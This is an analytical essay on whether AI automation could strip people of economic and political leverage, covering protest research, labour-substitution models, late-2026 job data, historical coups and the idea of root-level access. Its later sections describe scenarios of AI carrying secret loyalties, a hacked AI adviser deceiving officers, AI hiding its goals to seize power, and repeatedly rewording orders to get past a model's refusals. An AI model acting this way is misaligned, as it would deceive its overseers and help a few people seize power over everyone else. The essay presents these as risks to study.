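In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, in large part because more people took part in them. Dahl and colleagues report that, at their peak, nonviolent revolutions involved an average of 1.6% of the population and armed insurgencies 0.4%. Large, varied crowds are also more likely to include friends and relatives of the security forces, and those forces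 may then change sides.

These success rates do not show that any given movement would double its chances by giving up violence. Dahl and colleagues cite evidence that movements with many potential supporters are more likely to choose nonviolence, while small separatist groups more often take up arms. A campaign also counts as successful if it achieves its main aim, which may not be democracy. Egyptians removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the military took power in a coup two years later. Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022) note in *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change* that people also mobilise in support of autocracy.

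Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010. Only about 8% of violent campaigns had succeeded, so nonviolence kept its relative advantage. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to the movements themselves. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. They have also relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, and more of them have included a violent fringe. Other researchers point to governments' use of information technology to identify opposition leaders without provoking a wider backlash.

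The earlier success of protest may have been unusual. Dahl and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis in which nonviolent mobilisation had a clear positive effect on democracy only between 1980 and 2010, a period that includes the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. It is therefore hard to tell whether protest has lost power or returned to its usual level of success.

Hong Kong's protesters in 2019 had many of the advantages associated with successful movements. They turned out in huge numbers, and pro-democracy candidates won 81% of the seats in that year's local elections. The city's government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests. Beijing then imposed a national security law in 2020, and by May 2022 police had arrested more than 10,000 people for protest-related offences. The protesters could disrupt their own city, but Beijing drew almost all of its soldiers,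 officials and revenue from elsewhere.

### What if almost nobody were needed?

No society has ever managed without most people's labour, so all these studies compare people who were needed more with people who were needed less. They cannot show what happens when the need approaches zero. The historical record is compatible with two possibilities: rights could weaken gradually as leverage falls, or they could hold for a long time and then fail quickly once rulers no longer needed even soldiers and officials.

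The Gulf monarchies come nearest to such a society, and they do not fit a simple rule that people are treated well when they are needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few political rights and the state can deport them. Citizens are much less necessary to the economy, yet they receive generous benefits. Fear of unrest may be one reason. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia, which had no elected national parliament, announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A controlling group that had no use for people's work might likewise give them benefits to prevent a revolt, but the evidence on franchise extension gives little reason to expect this if people could no longer revolt.

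Most of this research also concerns how people gain rights, while the argument about AI is largely about whether they would keep them. The oil studies suggest that people under an autocracy would find it harder to win a say in government if their rulers had an independent income. They provide much less evidence about established democracies. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, as did the United States after it ended the draft, but both governments still needed their people in other ways.

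## Would automating work take away people's bargaining power?

Economists' models of a world where machines do most of the work include three quantities that are easy to confuse. The wage is what a worker earns. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Leverage here means the output that would be lost if workers stopped working. Wages can rise while the labour share and leverage collapse.

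### How workers can earn more and matter less

A standard formula for the way an economy combines machines and people is:

Y = [0.4·K^ρ + 0.6·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is the quantity of machines and L is labour, which stays at 1. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 give workers 60% of income at the start, when K is also 1. ρ (rho) sets how easily machines can replace people. Economists usually measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2% more machines per worker. At ρ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5, so the same rise leads firms to use only about 0.5% more.

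If machines substitute easily for people, with ρ = 0.5, the formula takes the square roots of K and L, weights them, adds them and squares the result. With K = 1, output is 1. If everyone strikes, the labour term disappears and the machines alone produce 0.4², or 0.16, so the strike cuts output by 84%. With K = 100, output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or about 21.2, and the machines alone could produce 16, so a total strike cuts output by only about 24%.

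The wage still rises if firms compete for workers, because they then pay what a little more labour would add to output. That amount grows from 0.6 to 2.76 as people get far more machines to work with. But the machine owners' income grows from 0.4 to 18.4, so labour's share of income falls from 60% to 13%.

If machines substitute poorly for people, with ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.4/K + 0.6/L). Raising K to 100 lifts output only to 1.66, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. Workers receive about 99% of that output, and without them the economy produces nothing, however many machines it has.

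| Case | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost in a total strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitution, K = 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% | 84% |
| Easy substitution, K = 100 | 21.16 | 2.76 | 13% | 24% |
| Poor substitution, K = 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 60% | 100% |
| Poor substitution, K = 100 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 99% | 100% |

Workers earn more under easy substitution, with a wage of 2.76 compared with 1.64, but they lose most of their leverage, so rising pay is not evidence that people are keeping their bargaining power.

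A 24% loss of output would still be a disaster, roughly the size of the fall in American output during the Great Depression. Workers with a 13% labour share could do great damage if they all stopped together. Their leverage becomes negligible only if machines keep multiplying. At K = 10,000, a total strike would reduce output by about 3%, while the wage would be about 40 times its original level.

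The formula treats all workers as interchangeable, but some groups would have much more leverage than others. A few hundred people who run an electricity grid could stop far more than their share of output. The example therefore measures what the workforce could withhold as a whole.

### Will AI replace people or make them scarcer?

*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), which uses the same type of formula, concludes that wages and jobs after the arrival of human-level AI depend above all on how well it substitutes for labour. The record of earlier machines suggests that it will be a poor substitute. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. In a response to their essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht likewise says that most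 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below one.

Trammell and Patel explain the pattern with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and the pay of people who can swing them rises. This has kept inequality from compounding. They expect advanced AI and robotics to end this pattern, because robots will be able to work without people. If so, we can't use the 2,419 estimates to predict what will happen, because they are based on machines that needed operators.

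Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case where computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. "Supplementary" work, which may include live performance and hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

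If only people did some bottleneck job while computing power kept growing, everything else would become abundant and that job would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers for it. Machines therefore eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in this future "we would not be missed". To use invented numbers, if replacing the whole workforce would take 100 units of computing power and the economy has another 100, people produce half of its output. If it has 9,900, they produce 1%, and a total strike would reduce output by 1%.

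The economy is far from that point by Restrepo's own figures. The world's computers can together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain perhaps 10^16 to 10^18, so all those computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude because a program may need far less computation than a brain for the same task, but it shows how much Restrepo's conclusion depends on continued growth in computing power.

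Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much to stay. Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land. The argument in effect relies on exit, which protects people only if somebody lets them have the land, energy and tools to live without AI.

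In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today would be moving from partial to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value their work adds. Restrepo's wage floor comes from competition between employers, so it would offer little protection against a controlling group that could suppress that competition.

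Other economists doubt that machines will take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains important if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is people's capacity to check what AI produces, because unchecked work can look useful while doing harm. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reduce the disagreement to whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, sufficiently powerful machines can eventually do them all; otherwise, some work will always remain for people.

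If some essential work still needed humans, the people who could do it would keep their bargaining power, but perhaps most people would not. If almost anyone could do the work, displaced workers could move into it and a general strike would still hurt. If it required rare expertise in checking AI systems, a few thousand specialists might become very powerful while everyone else became dispensable. The group controlling the AI would also have a strong incentive to automate any work that gave outsiders leverage.

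Workers' bargaining power also depends on how quickly automation comes. In Restrepo's model, adjustment is gradual when a shortage of computing power limits automation. When automation is limited by what AI systems can do, wages jump up and down as each new ability arrives, and workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do may earn large temporary premiums. These workers might have unusual leverage for a while.

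### Why might a rich state neglect its people?

Drago and Laine explain why a government might choose not to tax the owners of the machines and give everyone a comfortable income, even though it could. States build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI companies supplied the revenue, educating a child would no longer bring the state a financial return. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A shift towards a similar dependence on AI revenue would be a warning sign.

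People's preference for human workers protects jobs only if someone is able and willing to pay for them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but parents without wages cannot pay for schools, and a state that gains nothing from educated citizens may not want to.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the rich. He describes a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells the cars, pays taxes on the business and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that farm its land, sew its clothes and clean its house. Unlike a feudal lord, who needed peasants to grow his food, the family would then need neither workers nor customers. The state would have no sales, wages or profits to tax.

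Carvalho adds that workers' leverage could either disappear or pass to the companies that supply the AI. A company whose AI did much of a country's work could withdraw it, with the same effect as a national strike.

Carvalho presents all this as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. The argument about incentives is strong, but it covers only part of what makes governments spend. Drago and Laine themselves say that states also care about their citizens because citizens can vote leaders out or threaten their hold on power, and that reason would remain if states lost their taxpayers. Oman's oil income gave its rulers little need of taxpayers, yet the country cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, argue that the choices of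 such rulers reflect the threats they see to their survival. Loss of tax revenue would therefore do the most harm where people could also no longer remove or threaten a government.

### Jobs in late 2026

American employers still need nearly everyone who wants to work. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). But the number of jobs fell by 6,000, the workforce had shrunk by a million in a year, and hourly pay had risen 3% while prices rose 3.7%. One economist still called the report "awesomely strong", because employers were short of people to hire.

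Young workers show the clearest signs of change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the firms studied rose by about 6%.

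The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help with their own work. Drago and Laine had predicted in 2025 that companies would start by cutting entry-level hiring because this attracts less attention than layoffs. This result only weakly supports the rest of their forecast, that automation will move up through management, because firms often cut hiring first in ordinary slowdowns too.

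AI may not be the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the Stanford study flawed. That version had estimated a 16% relative decline. In the new version, the gap remains after excluding technology firms and allowing for higher interest rates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

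Other researchers have found similar drops in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that studies using different data and methods have reached a range of results.

So far, AI may have weakened the position of people trying to enter some professions, but it has not made workers in general dispensable. Reduced hiring is hard to resist, though, because people who were never hired cannot go on strike.

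Workers who already have jobs can still bargain over automation. Hollywood writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their new contract, which runs until 2030, keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports. The dockworkers got these terms while ships could not unload without them, and when the contract expires they will have to renegotiate with whatever leverage they have then.

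### Do people have to work to keep their rights?

Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet they have legal rights and receive a large part of public spending. Even Carvalho, who considers today's welfare states unsustainable, doubts that governments could dismantle them, citing the likely political consequences of ending Social Security, the American state pension. Perhaps everyone could do well without being economically useful, as millions of people already do.

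But pensioners and children live among people whom the state does need. Payroll taxes on workers fund most of Social Security. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and children will become workers. A government that abandoned either group would anger the people who keep it running. The objection shows that people can have secure rights without being useful, but not that rights would remain secure if nobody were useful, because pensioners would then have no indispensable relatives to take their side.

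People who owned a fair portion of the machines through shares could lose their jobs and still be rich. In the example with easy substitution and K = 100, income from the machines is nearly seven times the workers' income.

Few people own anything like that today. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares well over 0.9. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Many AI companies are also privately held, so ordinary savers cannot buy into them directly. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in recent years.

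Governments could spread ownership more widely. Trammell and Patel think this should become politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because a state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The obstacle is that owners can move new investment abroad, which automation would make easier because a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere.

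Owning shares would replace workers' lost income better than their lost bargaining power. Selling shares does not cut production the way walking out of a job does, because someone else buys them and the machines keep running. Shareholders can vote at company meetings, and if ownership were wide enough, they could in principle replace the managers. But they have that power only while courts enforce it against the people who control the machines. Widespread ownership would give millions of people a reason to defend the courts, but would not by itself give them a way to do so.

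Most customers are ordinary people, but Drago and Laine argue that companies' need for customers may not protect people's bargaining power, because an economy can produce for other buyers. Mines, power companies, data centres and robot makers could trade with one another and serve the projects of governments and the very rich, such as settling Mars. Companies also wouldn't gain by funding their own customers. If a company pays 100 in tax and people spend that 100 on its products, it gets its money back but has given the products away. Companies that depend on mass sales would suffer badly if wages disappeared, so many might lobby for a basic income, but they would have less influence as the economy moved towards firms that sell to one another.

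Voters are a more serious obstacle, because a majority can tax machines even if the machines' owners don't need the majority's labour. Trammell and Patel reject the view that democracy must fail once workers lose their economic power. They write that real power may come from being "necessary for production" or from being "sufficient for destruction", and many people might have destructive power even if few were needed for production. They compare the problem to exercise, which people used to get through work and now have to go to the gym for. Similarly, a society that no longer needed workers might find another way to keep power widely shared.

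They do not say what the equivalent of the gym would be. Their example of destructive power is someone who threatens to release an engineered virus, which could give a few skilled people power over everyone else without giving the majority any say. Governments would have good reasons to prevent such threats. Ordinary unrest is a better candidate, since it needs no special skills and has helped to win votes before, but it frightens a government only if the forces sent to suppress it might fail or refuse.

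## Would obedient machines remove the need for willing soldiers and officials?

A president who wants to arrest the opposition can't do it alone. Others have to draft the order, find the addresses, drive the trucks and guard the cells, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the targets. Dictators also depend on other people, and as Amodei points out, those who carry out their orders often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.

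### Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's Communist government, which had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop them. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party leader in the city, asked Berlin what to do, got no clear answer and told the forces to hold back. A much larger crowd marched the following Monday, and two days later East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post.

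In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, sent tanks into Moscow and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's special unit Alpha inspected the building, concluded that an assault would kill many people, and refused to take part. Some tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. The plotters withdrew the army on the third day, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year. Participants disagree about who refused first and whether anyone gave a final order to attack.

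On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the power to cancel it. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court's 2025 verdict removing Yoon from office, he told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall to get in, and the Assembly voted against martial law within hours. The court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

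That phrase covers a wide range of conduct. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Lee Jin-woo, who headed the army command that defends the capital, asked his subordinates whether they could carry out his order, and they told him it was hard even to get in. About 40 of his 200 soldiers reached the grounds, and none entered the main building. A year later, Lee took back his testimony that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, according to IANS's *Ex-military commander recants testimony on Yoon's alleged order to arrest lawmakers* (2025). The former defence minister had already denied giving such an order. He said he had told commanders to bring out the *yowon* (commandos) and they misheard it as *euiwon* (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025).

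The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had decided not to carry out an order to arrest lawmakers, Financial News (2025) reported. But he had also sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office for doing so, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

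I-CONnect's *The professional duty to resist unlawful orders* counts Colonel Cho Sung-hyun among the "hidden heroes" because he told his troops that night not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Prosecutors have since charged him with taking part in the insurrection, and Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* quotes them as saying his conduct was not a refusal. They have evidence that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*.

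Many of these men seem to have obeyed slowly or in part, and their slowness gave the lawmakers time to vote. People who would never dare to defy a president can resist this way, because a superior cannot easily tell reluctance from confusion. A machine that carried out orders promptly and reported accurately would remove this form of resistance.

### Why officers watch one another

Conscience explains only some refusals. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. The plotters win if they can make officers believe the coup will succeed. The side with more guns or more public support does not necessarily win, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains.

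Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer gains 10 by backing the winning side and loses 10 by backing the losing side. She also thinks the coup is wrong, so she loses another 4 if she joins it. If she gives the coup a 50% chance, the possible gain and loss cancel out on either side, and the extra loss from joining leads her to oppose it. If she gives it a 70% chance, joining is worth 7 − 3 − 4 = 0 and opposing is worth 3 − 7 = −4, so she joins. She switches sides once she puts the chance above 60%, even though she still thinks the coup is just as wrong.

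Plotters therefore try to seize the main radio station to tell every officer at once that resistance is minor. The plotters in Moscow controlled state television but used it badly. Viewers saw the hands of the coup's nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, trembling at a press conference, and the evening news showed Yeltsin standing on a tank.

Officers have good reason to care whether a coup succeeds. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that it is hard to tell from inside a coup whether it is succeeding and very dangerous to choose the wrong side. Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026) and has appealed (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave his former defence minister 23 years and his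 former head of military counterintelligence 10 years for a drone operation meant to create a pretext for martial law.

### How many people have to agree?

Suppose an order needs 20 officials, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient machines do 17 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining three officials go along is 0.9³, or about 73%. A leader can therefore overcome most of the resistance without replacing everyone in an essential post.

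A refusal stops an order only if nobody else will do the job. If the leader has a substitute for each of the 20 officials, and substitutes also refuse 10% of the time, both people refuse a given job only 1% of the time and the order goes through about 82% of the time. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned Xu, other commanders led the troops, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people in early June. If an obedient machine could take over from any official who refused, the order would always go through, even if people still held all 20 jobs.

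Singh's work suggests that real officials do not decide independently. If the other 19 copied the first, the order would go through 90% of the time. But a would-be autocrat also has to consider that one visible refusal could lead all the others to refuse.

### A million copies, one decision

Copies of one AI model are likely to decide alike because they share the same training. Given the same order and the same facts, a million copies may all make the same choice. If the chance of refusal were 10%, all the copies would refuse together about one time in ten and otherwise all obey.

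Copies of the same model would not behave identically, because chance plays some part in what a model produces and drones in different places have different information. But scattered refusals would matter little. If 100,000 of a million interchangeable drones refused, the other 900,000 could do the work.

If every copy of a model refused an order, the order would fail more completely than it could with any human army. The copies would have no careers or families to protect, and none would need to guess what the others would do. Developers could therefore try to train models to refuse unlawful orders.

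A leader could test such a model in private, which he can't safely do with his officers. Any officer he approaches about a plot may report it, so he can approach only a few. With unmonitored access to a model, he could try one justification after another. If the model had a 90% chance of refusing each version of an order, and those chances were independent, at least one of 20 versions would get through 88% of the time. Rewording the order would help much less if the refusals all came from one firm rule in the model.

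### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what could happen once AI outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. It starts from the premise that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. It argues that AI could bypass this loyalty in three ways.

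The most direct way to do without willing soldiers and officials is to replace them with AI that is loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances they will carry out his illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

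Writing a better rule would be difficult because the robots might have to act while a court and a president disagree about what is legal, or without enough information to judge. Generals may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can judge an order unlawful. Today's military AI avoids the problem by following instructions and leaving human operators responsible for complying with the law.

The AI that an army or ministry used could also have a secret loyalty. A human conspirator has to recruit accomplices one at a time, and each of them might talk, whereas one compromised model could fill thousands of posts. Officials would have no reason to refuse to work with it because they would not know whose orders it was following. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI company the most likely to plant such a loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might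 also try.

In 2025, the report judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and that the deceptive behaviour researchers had produced in models was basic and easy to discover. It expects this to change as AI does more of the work of developing AI and fewer people see what is going on. Detection methods will also improve, and the report leaves open whether they will improve faster than methods of concealment. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company they were checking had much better AI.

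The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If progress became much faster, a few months' lead could be an enormous advantage, and executives or senior officials might keep the best systems to themselves on security grounds. A small group with such systems might hack into an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build its own. Today, a military force is hard to build in secret because it takes many people and a long time.

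Exclusive access could be enough even if the army were still human. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a group of senior officers hacks into it. The adviser then tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. It serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, and officers might find it more convincing than a broadcast because they are used to trusting it. The officer in the example above would join as soon as the adviser persuaded her that the coup had a better than 60% chance of succeeding.

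These dangers reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a powerful AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there were loyal enough to support a coup. The scenarios illustrate how a coup could happen but are not evidence of how likely one is. All of them depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most also require that armies or governments have handed important work over to it.

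### What machines do for states in late 2026

No government in late 2026 could replace its army, police force or civil service with machines. Amodei wrote in January that drone warfare in Ukraine was not fully autonomous yet. Some drones there can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, so the attack continues if jamming cuts the radio link. A few older weapons act alone in narrower settings. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used to defend ships since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person to approve each shot, but it cannot occupy a city or arrest members of parliament.

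Police forces use drones and remote-controlled robots, but officers operate them and make the arrests. Civil service work suits software better, since much of it is applying rules to files. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how automation can remove human judgment without any advanced AI. Officials used to check about 20,000 possible welfare overpayments a year. From 2016, a simple program sent as many as 20,000 notices a week, using an unlawful method to calculate what people owed. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The program replaced clerks who might have questioned individual cases, though other officials designed the scheme and defended it for years.

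After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a narrower promise and could leave smaller actions to machines.

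China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

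The two governments had made more specific plans in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises. These measures might prevent an accidental war, but they have little to do with how a government treats its own people.

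Even a binding rule that a human must take part in every military decision would not restore the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate. If a president ordered a drone army to surround parliament, the president's own involvement would satisfy the rule. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

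### Mechanics, cautious generals and suspicious leaders

Machines need fuel, repairs, ammunition and electricity, and people provide nearly all of this today. If machines replaced soldiers, the soldiers' influence might pass to mechanics and power workers. Forethought replies that robots could eventually do the physical work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

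Until then, mechanics would be better placed to weaken a regime than to stop a coup. A coup can be over in a night, using machines they have already repaired. Staying in power for years requires a steady supply of parts and electricity, so the people who provide them could still bargain. They would have less influence over a ruler who had large stocks or could buy from abroad.

Armies are also cautious about what they buy, and generals have reason to avoid weapons that could be turned on them. Forethought expects armies to set this caution aside if a rival country automates first, especially if AI speeds up military research. It also points out that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

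That last condition matters, because a partly automated army would still contain people who could intervene. But in Singh's terms, a small force of machines that would never change sides might persuade human officers to stay out of the way by making the plotters look more likely to win. Caution can still help, particularly if it leads armies to use several unrelated models. If an order needed three such models, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, it would go through 73% of the time, the same as with three officials.

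A leader might not trust the machines either, because they might be secretly loyal to the company that made them or have goals of their own. But Forethought warns that AI could hide its goals, help a coup succeed and then take power from the people who staged it.

A careful leader may hesitate to rely on an AI system while nobody can verify what it will do. But rulers have always depended on guards who might betray them, and officers of the Roman emperor Caligula's own guard killed him. A leader would have to decide whether the machines were riskier than the people they replaced. An AI company's executives could examine their own system closely, so they would probably trust it more readily than would a president who had bought it from them. The president would also depend on the company for updates and repairs, and would have to keep its executives on his side, much as earlier rulers did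 with their generals.

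## What would root-level access mean in practice?

Whoever updates a government's AI can change how it behaves, even if someone else gives it orders. Computer administrators call this kind of power over a single machine "root access".

### Root on one computer

Most of the world's servers run operating systems modelled on Unix, which give ordinary users limited permissions. A student on a university server can edit her own essays but can't open her professor's exam. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, programs running under the account called root traditionally bypass every permission check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Root can therefore read the exam, change the marks, take ownership of the professor's files and stop any program she is running. Root can also switch off auditing and edit the logs to hide these actions.

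The professor can't defend herself from inside the machine, because root can change any file or program she sets up there. But some checks on root lie outside it. She might have printed the marks, a colleague's computer might receive a copy of the log every minute, the dean could dismiss the administrator, and anyone in the room could unplug the machine.

### A borrowed term

"Root-level access" has no clear origin as a political term. The Record uses it literally in *USAID staff accuses DOGE of jeopardizing safety, accessing security clearance data*. Employees of America's foreign-aid agency alleged that members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had root access to the agency's computers. The Atlantic used a similar phrase from video games, "God mode", according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Has 'God Mode' Access to Government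 Data* (2025). In *Watch out humans*, Harari (2023) wrote that AI had hacked civilisation's "operating system", but he was writing about machines that can use language, not about a person with special permissions.

*The Sysadmin State* (Hoof, 2025) comes closest to the political meaning of root-level access. It describes a state in which system administrators, or sysadmins, govern through the rules they set to keep vital infrastructure secure. Modern security systems check every user against a central list of permissions. Hoof argues that governments built these systems to keep intruders out, but that anyone who controls the list can use it to cut off the government's own staff.

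People in online communities saw much earlier that administrator power is political. LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990, had administrators called "wizards", whom CSUN's *Off to See the Wizards* compares to Unix superusers. Players disliked a small group having absolute power, according to a Stanford University history, and LambdaMOO's founder gave some of the wizards' duties to a review board. In 1992 the wizards announced that they would leave social disputes to the players. They had never given up their accounts, so they were able to take that power back in 1996. Schneider (2022) argues in *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life* that the software of today's large platforms has an "implicit feudalism" that gives administrators absolute rule over their communities.

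Applied to a society's AI systems, *root-level access* is the ability to change what a system does, override its other users, shut them out and alter the record, with nobody inside the system able to refuse. That gives four tests:

1. Can the holder change the rules that the system follows?
2. Can the holder override what other people decide?
3. Can the holder shut other people out?
4. Can the holder alter the record of what happened?

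A landlord with a master key does not have root-level access to a tenancy. He can enter the tenant's flat against her wishes and change the locks, but he can't rewrite her copy of the lease, and a court can order him to let her back in.

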